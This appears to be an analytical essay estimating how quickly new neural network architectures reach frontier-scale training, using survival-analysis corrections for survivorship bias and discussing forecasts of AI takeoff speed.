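This is right truncation, which has a large literature in medicine. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) illustrate it in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* with people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. A patient whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in those records only if they died in less than 16 days. For a patient who fell ill on 31 March, the limit was five days. The records therefore make the time from symptoms to death look shorter than it was, and the patients who fell ill last seem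 to have died fastest. Similarly, a list of successful architectures compiled in 2026 cannot include a 2022 design that takes more than four years to succeed.

Statisticians developed many of the corrections during the AIDS epidemic. They wanted to know how long the disease takes to appear after infection, but most early records covered only people who were already ill. Medley, Anderson and Cox (1987), in *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, cite recent estimates of 4.5 and 15 years. They estimated an average of 8.2 years for patients infected between ages 5 and 59. Researchers had studied the disease for only about six years, so few records could cover a period that long.

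Rapid growth makes the bias worse because a larger share of the cases is recent. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* describes this effect early in an outbreak. If the number of new designs doubles every year in the ten-year example, the average lag among visible successes falls to 3.1 years, although the true average is still six. The number of published architectures has also grown quickly, so the lag measured from recent successes is probably too short.

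One correction compares only cases that were old enough to show the longer lag. Let D(j) be the number of recorded successes with a lag of exactly j years. Let M(j) be the number that had a lag of j years or less and started early enough for a j-year lag to appear in the record. The share of lags up to t years is then the product, over every j greater than t, of

1 − D(j)/M(j)

In the example, only the designs from 2015 to 2017 are old enough to have succeeded after a nine-year lag. All three designs have succeeded, and on average 1.5 of them took nine years. The formula correctly gives the share with a three-year lag as 1 − 1.5/3, or 50%.

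However, no correction can recover lags longer than the period the record covers. Seaman and colleagues show that truncated data are equally consistent with all cases having their event within the observed period and with only one in a thousand doing so. An analyst can assume a smooth curve and extend it beyond the data, but even a perfect fit to the observed part is no evidence that the extension is right. So, again, π cannot be estimated from successful architectures alone.

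Censoring is a milder problem than truncation because a censored design is still on the list, even though observation ended before its outcome was clear, while a truncated design is missing from the list. Analysts sometimes drop unfinished cases to avoid censoring, but *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* points out that this creates truncation. Keeping the unfinished cases and using a method that accounts for their unknown outcomes is better.

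### Start dates and ancestors

A lag also depends on which paper it is measured from. Researchers described mixtures of experts in 1991, and Narang and colleagues trace the transformer version to a 2018 paper. Google's Switch Transformer, from January 2021, was probably a frontier run. The lag to that run is 30 years from the 1991 paper, about two years from the 2018 paper, and zero from the well-known Switch Transformer paper, which already reported the large model.

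Gated feed-forward networks have a similar history. The gate first appeared in a convolutional language model in December 2016, and a Google researcher added it to the transformer in February 2020. Google's PaLM used it in April 2022, a lag of 5.3 years from the first paper and 2.2 years from the second.

A reasonable rule is to measure the lag from the first paper that describes the operation in the form the large model used. Starting with the famous paper usually makes the lag too short, since a paper often becomes famous because it made an old idea work. The earliest related version may never have been usable, so starting there makes the lag too long. The same rule has to apply to failures, or their ages will not be comparable with the lags of the successes.

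The length of the lag also depends on which design gets credit for a large model. According to the model card for *Kimi K3*, 69 of the model's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, and each token passes through 16 of 896 experts. The lag to the model's release in July 2026 could therefore be nine months if counted from Kimi Delta Attention, six years from the linear transformer, or 35 years from mixtures of experts.

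It could even count as a success for Performer, which also avoids computing the full table of attention scores but cannot overwrite what it has stored.

Even small differences between architectures can affect results. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* compares Kimi Delta Attention with Gated DeltaNet, a similar design with one decay factor per attention head instead of one per row of the state. In models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching to Kimi Delta Attention raised mathematics scores by about two to six percentage points. K3's success is therefore weak evidence that the designs of 2020, which differ from it much more, would have worked at the same size.

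Crediting an architecture with the success of a later one derived from it distorts both parts of the forecast. It counts a failure as a success, which raises π, and it adds a long lag to G(t).

### Lists that include the failures

The best protection against survivorship bias is to start with a list written before the outcomes were clear. Medical researchers have done this for laboratory discoveries. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a follow-up of 101 articles from 1979 to 1983 in which researchers promised a major clinical application. By 2003, 27 of the technologies had been through a randomised trial, and 19 had at least one positive result. Only five were in licensed use, and one was in wide use. The success rate was 27%, 5% or 1%, depending on whether success means reaching a randomised trial, licensed use or wide use.

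*Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* found that when such a discovery did lead to a treatment, the median time to the first highly cited human study was 24 years. The follow-up of the 101 articles lasted about as long, so some of the apparent failures may only have been slow.

For neural networks, Google's two controlled tests of transformer variants provide similar lists. Narang and colleagues' 2021 study lists 11 variants that change the whole architecture, not counting smaller changes such as new activation functions. Tay and colleagues refer to ten architectures in their 2022 study, but they describe 12, or 11 without the plain transformer.

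The Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts that sends each token to a single expert, so it makes sense to count the two as one design. Without duplicates, the lists then contain 15 designs. Their outcomes as of December 2026 depend on what counts as success:

- Under the strict definition, a frontier run must have used the design's main operation in the form its inventors published.
- Under the loose definition, any very large run is enough, and so is an altered form or a later design with the same basic idea.

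The loose definition deliberately credits some ancestors, so it should overstate the success rate.

### Three strict successes

The Evolved Transformer, published in January 2019, is the most surprising success, given its results in later controlled tests. Before those tests, Google had already used it in Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) reports a perplexity of 10.2 for Meena's largest Evolved Transformer, compared with 10.7 for the largest plain transformer after the same number of training steps.

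Meena is small by current standards, but it was a frontier run when it was trained. Training took 1.12×10²³ FLOP, according to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), or about a third of GPT-3's compute. Epoch AI lists Meena as the first model on that scale since AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Meena used the Evolved Transformer, which had been published only a year earlier. That design never became standard, because reaching one frontier run is easier than staying in use.

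Mixtures of experts are a less certain case. The Switch Transformer took 8.22×10²² FLOP to train. Epoch AI names two models above 10²³ FLOP from 2017 and counts two more in 2020, although its summary gives a higher number for 2020 that does not fit the rest of the article. If the total is four, the Switch Transformer would have missed the top ten only if at least six other models fell between 8.22×10²² and 10²³ FLOP, which is unlikely. Google's earlier GShard model had 600 billion parameters but took only about a sixth as much compute as the Switch Transformer. GShard was still a very large run, so mixtures of experts have a shorter lag under the loose definition.

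PaLM is a clear case of a frontier training run that used gated feed-forward networks. It had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, using about 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP, or eight times GPT-3's compute. Tay and colleagues mention PaLM as a leading model with a "relatively vanilla" architecture, so gating already seemed ordinary by then.

The loose definition adds two successes. Performer counts because of MiniMax-01, the first very large model with linear attention. This is more defensible than it sounds, because Tay and colleagues tested a simplified Performer that did not try to approximate softmax and was close to the linear transformer. Product-key memory counts because of the Engram tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, even though Engram finds its rows differently.

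The table gives lags in years, calculated from whole months. A dash means no documented success.

| Design | First paper | List | Strict lag | Loose lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of softmaxes | Nov 2017 | 2022 | – | – |
| Weighted Transformer | Nov 2017 | 2021 | – | – |
| Universal Transformer | Jul 2018 | both | – | – |
| Transparent attention | Aug 2018 | 2021 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Nov 2018 | both | 2.2 | 1.6 |
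| Evolved Transformer | Jan 2019 | both | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lightweight convolution | Jan 2019 | both | – | – |
| Dynamic convolution | Jan 2019 | both | – | – |
| Product-key memory | Jul 2019 | 2021 | – | 7.2 |
| ALBERT | Sep 2019 | 2022 | – | – |
| Gated feed-forward network | Feb 2020 | 2022 | at most 2.2 | at most 2.2 |
| Synthesizer | May 2020 | 2021 | – | – |
| Funnel Transformer | Jun 2020 | both | – | – |
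| Performer | Sep 2020 | 2022 | – | 4.3 |
| MLP-Mixer | May 2021 | 2022 | – | – |

The dashes are less reliable than the numbers, because designs such as the Weighted Transformer attract little attention and a large model could have used one without anyone pointing it out.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

The designs on a list have different ages. A simple percentage treats a three-year-old design without a success as if it had failed for good. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard method in medical statistics, instead uses each design for as long as its history is available:

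1 − F(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁)·(1 − d₂/n₂)·…

Each lag up to t years at which a design succeeded contributes one factor. In that factor, d is the number of designs that succeeded at that lag, and n is the number that had been observed for at least that long and had not already succeeded. A design younger than that lag drops out of n and doesn't count as a failure.

Nine well-known designs make a good example because one of them, Hyena, is less than five years old. The others are neural Turing machines, capsule networks, the Sparse Transformer, Reformer, Linformer, the linear transformer, Performer and RETRO. Under the loose definition, three of the nine have succeeded:

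| Age in years | Event | Designs at risk | Factor | Estimated share successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Sparse Transformer in GPT-3 | 9 | 8/9 | 11% |
| 3.8 | Hyena's record ends | – | – | 11% |
| 4.3 | Performer credited with MiniMax-01 | 7 | 6/7 | 24% |
| 4.6 | Linear transformer in MiniMax-01 | 6 | 5/6 | 37% |

Counting Hyena as a failure would give 3/9, or 33%, and leaving it out would give 3/8, or 38%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of 37% is between the two because it uses the 3.8 years in which Hyena did not succeed and assumes nothing about later years.

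The method assumes that a young design has the same prospects as older designs had at its age. This is doubtful for neural networks. Efficient attention had little value when models worked with 2,000 tokens but became very valuable once they worked with a million, so a design from 2023 may have better prospects at age four than one from 2019 had.

### Results

The table gives the estimated chance of success within five and eight years of publication. The strict estimates are the same for both periods, because every strict success took less than three years.

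| List | Designs | Strict, 5 or 8 years | Loose, 5 years | Loose, 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues | 10 | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Tay and colleagues | 11 | 27% | 36% | 36% |
| Both, without duplicates | 15 | 20% | 27% | 36% |
| Nine well-known designs | 9 | 0% | 37% | 37% |

The combined list shows survivorship bias in real data. All three strict successes reached a frontier run within three years, so counting only the successes gives a 100% chance of arriving in that time, while counting all 15 designs gives 20%.

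The nine well-known designs don't give a useful success rate, because most of them are known as examples of designs that did not reach frontier training. Their strict rate of 0% also depends on treating GPT-3's sparse layers as an altered form of the Sparse Transformer. Counting them as the Sparse Transformer itself would raise the rate to 11%.

Adding four recent designs would change the loose result much more, raising the simple count from three of nine to seven of 13. Engram, Kimi Delta Attention, Attention Residuals and hyper-connections all reached very large models within about two years. But they attracted attention largely because very large models adopted them, so including them reintroduces survivorship bias.

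Under the strict definition, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals count as successes only if K3 was a frontier run. Moonshot has not disclosed K3's training tokens or GPU hours, according to a Chinese analysis of *Kimi K3*. Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, so the top ten lie above that level. K3 would need about 16 trillion tokens to reach that level. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens for the previous model, so K3 may well have passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but reaching the top ten probably required many times more compute.

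### How little 15 designs can show

With three successes among 15 designs, the 95% confidence interval for the strict rate is 4% to 48%. For the loose estimate at eight years, it is 16% to 67%. These intervals account only for chance variation in a small sample, not for mistakes in classification.

Reclassifying one doubtful case can change the result considerably. Transparent attention gave a network weighted connections to the outputs of earlier layers, which resembles the Attention Residuals in K3. If K3 counted as a frontier use of transparent attention, the loose estimate at eight years would rise from 36% to about half. If a design had to stay in use after its first frontier run, the Evolved Transformer would no longer count as a success, and the strict rate would fall to 13%.

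The lists are also less independent of the outcomes than they should be. Meena and the Switch Transformer appeared before Narang and colleagues published their study, and PaLM appeared before Tay and colleagues published theirs. The researchers may have included some designs because those designs had already worked in large models. A stricter test would follow only designs that had not yet reached a frontier run when one of the studies first tested them.

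This group has 13 designs, including gated feed-forward networks, which Narang and colleagues tested as a smaller change in 2021. At most one of the 13, the gated network, has since been used in a frontier training run. Counting it gives a success rate of 8%, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 36%. This is probably a fairer estimate for a design whose outcome is still unknown, although these designs have been followed for only four to six years.

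The sample is also narrow because Google employees ran both studies and helped invent ten of the 15 designs. All three strict successes are among those ten and first reached frontier scale at Google. Similarly, the medical follow-up found that discoveries with authors from industry were ten times as likely to reach human tests. A developer can try its own design without waiting for outside evidence, so these short lags may not apply to an idea from a university. But even if success had nothing to do with Google, all three successes would fall among its ten designs about a quarter of the time.

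Researchers could settle more of these questions with a much larger count. They would need to follow about 250 designs, chosen before anyone knew which would succeed, to measure a success rate of about 20% to within five percentage points.

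## What the failures imply for how fast a better architecture would reach scale

The speed of adoption matters in debates about AI risk because it limits how much warning people would get. Suppose someone found a design that reached the same capability with far less training compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts as progress in AI software. Forecasts of how soon a developer would train it with the largest compute available range from a few months to several years, and they are mostly based on designs that succeeded.

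Many of these forecasts concern a new "paradigm", which can include a different way of learning as well as a different architecture, so evidence about architectures applies to them only in part.

### Forecasts from past successes

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects an algorithm similar to the human brain's to overtake today's language models. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes, 2021), he estimated how long engineers would need to turn rough research code for such an algorithm into a system they could train at industrial scale. He based his estimate on deep learning, which took seven years to get from AlexNet in 2012, through Google's TensorFlow software in 2015 and its first TPU chip in 2016, to OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes shortened this to three to six years because much of the money, equipment and expertise would carry over.

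The field as a whole took the seven years between AlexNet (2012) and GPT-2 (2019) to build its tools. The time from a design to its use at scale varied much more. It was about 30 years for AlexNet, a convolutional network based on ideas from the 1980s, and less than two for GPT-2, a transformer.

The blogger Scott Alexander expects a much shorter delay. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026), he notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but attributes most of that time to scaling up, which laboratories have now done. A laboratory willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly give it enough compute. If language models stopped improving with scale, Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" while laboratories try the proposals they already have.

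Compute was probably not the main obstacle even for the transformer. DeepMind's Go programs passed 10²³ FLOP of training compute in 2017, the year the transformer came out, and GPT-3 took only about three times that much. The comparison is imperfect because playing millions of games is easier to spread over many machines than training one large network. But much of the time between the transformer and GPT-3 probably went into improving software and finding out whether a bigger language model was worth the money, and having large data centres ready would not remove that part of the delay.

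Alexander's explanation for the failures is that laboratories have little reason to risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. On this view, the record shows how laboratories behave when they don't need a replacement. If progress stalled and they spent years on known proposals without finding one, that would be evidence against his explanation. Efficient attention is the closest test so far, because developers needed a substitute once they worked with million-token texts. MiniMax took 17 months to adopt one method, drop it and release a model with another. That is longer than a few months, but MiniMax is only one company.

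### Superintelligence on a gaming GPU

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) estimates a different interval, which starts when the new paradigm first does something clearly relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and ends with superintelligence. Byrnes uses AGI to mean AI that could, for example, found and run a large company without human help, and superintelligence to mean AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects the interval to last at most about two years and take up to 30 person-years of research, equivalent to 15 researchers working for two years.

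Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, yet people with that design invented farming, science and computers. He concludes that intelligence has a relatively simple core that nobody has found yet. He guesses that a single gaming GPU would be enough to train a system with this core to human level. If so, tens of thousands of groups could train one, and the time to a frontier run would hardly matter.

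Byrnes's two years begin after most of the work, which he thinks happens while the paradigm is still obscure. He expects it to struggle to attract attention or money until it can do things that language models can't. Neural Turing machines and capsule networks never got past that stage, so they are evidence about the long search before the two years begin. For the whole time until AGI, he offers only a rough guess of 5 to 25 years.

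The best-known counterargument, from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), is that a slightly worse version of any technology is easier to build, so someone will build it first. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt applied this argument to Byrnes's scenario in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects the first useful version of a new paradigm to need massive compute, and thinks developers might combine it with language models. More than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone should be able to use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

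The designs that reached very large models fit this pattern. Kimi K3 mixes delta-rule layers with full attention, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash adds Engram's tables to a mixture of experts. Both developers changed some parts and kept others they already trusted. But this is weak evidence against Byrnes, who expects a new way of learning that would not mix well with imitating human text. For example, a person who hears a confusing statement asks what it means, whereas a language model in training learns to repeat it.

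Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about what the game of Go implies. Byrnes compares the new paradigm to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned without human examples. Making it as good as a skilled player took a lot of work, but making it far better took very little more. Greenblatt estimates that this second step would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. If an early version of the paradigm already needed the largest cluster, that increase would take two to three and a half years at the current fivefold annual growth. If it ran on a few GPUs, the extra compute would already exist.

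A system of the new kind that stayed useful but mediocre for several years would be evidence against Byrnes's view, while one that overtook language models on a few GPUs, with no weaker version already in use, would be evidence against Christiano's and Greenblatt's views.

Jumps of the size Byrnes expects are rare in the history of technology. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, such as bridge spans and the speed of Atlantic crossings, and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. About a third of the trends contained such an event, but this is an upper limit for technology in general because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to jump. AlexNet did not bring even a ten-year jump in image recognition. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of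 AGI*, also from AI Impacts, finds no convincing argument that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies. These findings concern the size of an advance and offer little evidence about how fast developers would adopt it.

### Working designs and promising designs

There is a good argument for ignoring the failures altogether when estimating how fast a better architecture would reach scale, because the failed architectures were worse. Capsule networks, for example, have gone nine years without a frontier run, but they did not work well in deep networks, so those nine years are not evidence of how long a design that does work would take.

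The record of successes then seems to give a clear answer. Of the 15 designs in Google's two controlled studies, three reached a frontier run in their published form, all within three years. But those three are the designs that developers used, and some of the other 12 might have worked if anyone had tried them at scale. The answer depends on how many:

| What is known about the design | Designs that fit | Share in a frontier run within three years |
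|---|---|---|
| Developers have used it in a frontier run | 3 | 100% |
| It works at scale, if 3 unused designs also would | 6 | 50% |
| It works at scale, if 6 unused designs also would | 9 | 33% |
| It looked promising at small scale | 15 | 20% |

Nobody knows which of the middle rows is closer to the truth. Sparse Access Memory, which was in neither study, is a real example of the problem. It matched the designs it was meant to replace, but no attempt to train it at large scale is documented. It is therefore reasonable to leave out designs that don't work, but that doesn't justify counting only the successes.

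Failures count toward the delay because nobody knows in advance which designs work, and finding out takes time. Suppose one promising design in five works, a thorough test takes four months, and preparing the largest run takes another year. A developer who already knew the right design would need 12 months. Testing designs one at a time would take five tests on average, for an average total of 32 months. Testing five at a time would reduce that average to about 18 months.

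Parallel testing removes most of the delay in this example because every test gives the right answer. Real tests are less reliable. Suppose instead that a test passes 80% of the designs that work and 20% of those that don't:

| Tests passed | Chance that the design works | Working designs not yet rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 94% | 51% |

A developer who wants to be 90% sure before committing to a frontier run needs three tests, which together reject about half of the designs that work. This estimate assumes the tests make independent mistakes. Three small experiments provide much less assurance if they all miss the same weakness, as MiniMax's early tests did with multi-hop reasoning.

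Even an improvement that needs no new architecture can be delayed by the need for expensive experiments. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing training compute between a bigger model and more data. It favoured models that were too big, and DeepMind corrected it only in 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests that the correction came late because the error mattered little until models became very large, and because finding it took many massive training runs.

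Large gains should be easier to recognise than small ones. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to need less than a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022, whereas Hyena saved 18% compared with a transformer. A thousandfold gain would be obvious without careful statistics, so the failures may be a poor guide to how fast such a design would reach scale. But some of the failures also showed large gains on particular measures. The linear transformer generated images up to 4,000 times as fast as its baseline, and RETRO, with 25 times fewer parameters, performed comparably to GPT-3 on one collection of texts. Neither result meant that the finished model would be better overall, so developers have good reason to doubt similar results from a new architecture.

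Some valuable gains, like the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, hardly show up in small tests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly finds that the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at scale. A developer who judged designs by small tests could reject the one that would help a large model most.

The failures would matter much less if small-scale tests nearly always identified the designs that work at large scale. Laboratories would then lose only weeks to a false lead, and the time that successful architectures took to reach frontier training would be a good guide to how long a better one would take. Laboratories could check how reliable these tests are by comparing early results with what later worked, but they don't publish such records.

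### Cheaper tests and better-tuned rivals

Testing a design at a given size now takes a much smaller share of a developer's compute. Grok 4's estimated training compute would cover about 1,600 runs the size of GPT-3's, so a developer could train all 15 designs at that size with less than 1% of the compute of one frontier run, which would have been infeasible in 2020.

However, a GPT-3-sized test is now as far below the frontier as a run of 2×10²⁰ FLOP was in GPT-3's time. Because the rankings of architectures can change with size, a cautious developer would also want a test closer to full scale. If cost is proportional to compute, a test with a tenth of Grok 4's compute would cost about $49 million. That cost rises as frontier runs grow, so bigger budgets speed up the early tests more than the last one.

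The transformer has also become harder to beat. Byrnes estimates that adapting a training program to its hardware can make it perhaps 20 times as efficient as a careless first version. The transformer has had nine years of this work. A design built on a new operation would start with little of it, so it could need far less computation and still take longer to train.

A new design might also have to catch up on other improvements. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a gain of about 4,000-fold over eight years. If that gain came from thousands of small discoveries about transformers, a rival would have to repeat many of them. But Byrnes attributes most of it to the transformer's growing advantage at scale and to the corrected rule for dividing compute. He thinks other improvements to the core learning algorithm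 have added at most about tenfold since 2018, in which case a new design could catch up quickly. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him, though they cover progress only up to 2023.

### AI systems as researchers

AI could do much of this catching up, as an early version of Kimi K3 did when it optimised GPU programs for its own developers. That would remove an obstacle, since missing software was one reason MiniMax returned to full attention.

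AI would do less to shorten the wait for training runs. Suppose a design takes 30 months to reach a frontier run, with 12 months spent on programming and analysis and 18 months waiting for results. If AI makes the programming and analysis ten times as fast, the total falls only to about 19 months. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, also treats experiments and training runs as bottlenecks. It argues that better algorithms could make experiments more efficient, so that progress could keep accelerating. These efficiency gains would shorten a new architecture's lag only if they also applied to that architecture.

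Byrnes expected language models to remain useful tools for researchers, like programming software, rather than become researchers themselves. In the same 2025 post, he used the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, to show that an important insight can stay hidden for a long time despite large rewards. AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026. That counts against his low expectations of language models, but it doesn't show that AI could establish a new architecture just as quickly. Unlike checking a proof, confirming that an architecture works at scale requires a large training run.

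The most direct outside evidence on AI-led research in 2026 is METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. A steady fall in the time between a design's first small test and its first large run would be more convincing evidence. Engram and Kimi Delta Attention reached very large models only eight and nine months after publication. But in both cases the developer was adopting its own design, so the short lags may have little to do with AI.

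### Architectures that nobody announces

In June 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google to lead architecture research at OpenAI, according to Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026). Shazeer co-wrote the transformer paper and was an early developer of mixtures of experts. Google had brought him back two years earlier in a deal worth about $2.7 billion. OpenAI evidently considers architecture research important, but it may never publish what his team finds. Greenblatt describes algorithmic progress in language models as "substantially proprietary".

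Secrecy could make the estimated success rate too low or too high. If two of the 12 designs without a documented frontier run are already in use inside closed models, the true rate for Google's 15 designs is 33% instead of 20%. But laboratories also keep their failures private. If they had secretly tried 30 other designs and used three of them, the rate for all 45 would be 13%.

The dates are unreliable too. If a laboratory publishes a design only after it has worked in a frontier run, the lag between publication and frontier use appears to be zero or even negative, however long the private testing took. When a laboratory secretly adopts a published design, outsiders still count the design as a failure, and its apparent lag keeps growing.

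Secrecy also affects how long a design actually takes to reach scale. The laboratory that invents it can move quickly because it doesn't have to convince anyone else. Other developers have to rediscover it, and can't test it the way Moonshot tested DeepSeek's constrained hyper-connections.

Byrnes sees one possible benefit in secrecy. A group that was far ahead and kept its algorithm secret could give up part of its lead to test each step for safety. He expects this to delay superintelligence by months at best, and the secrecy would leave outsiders unable to assess the risk or do much of the safety research.
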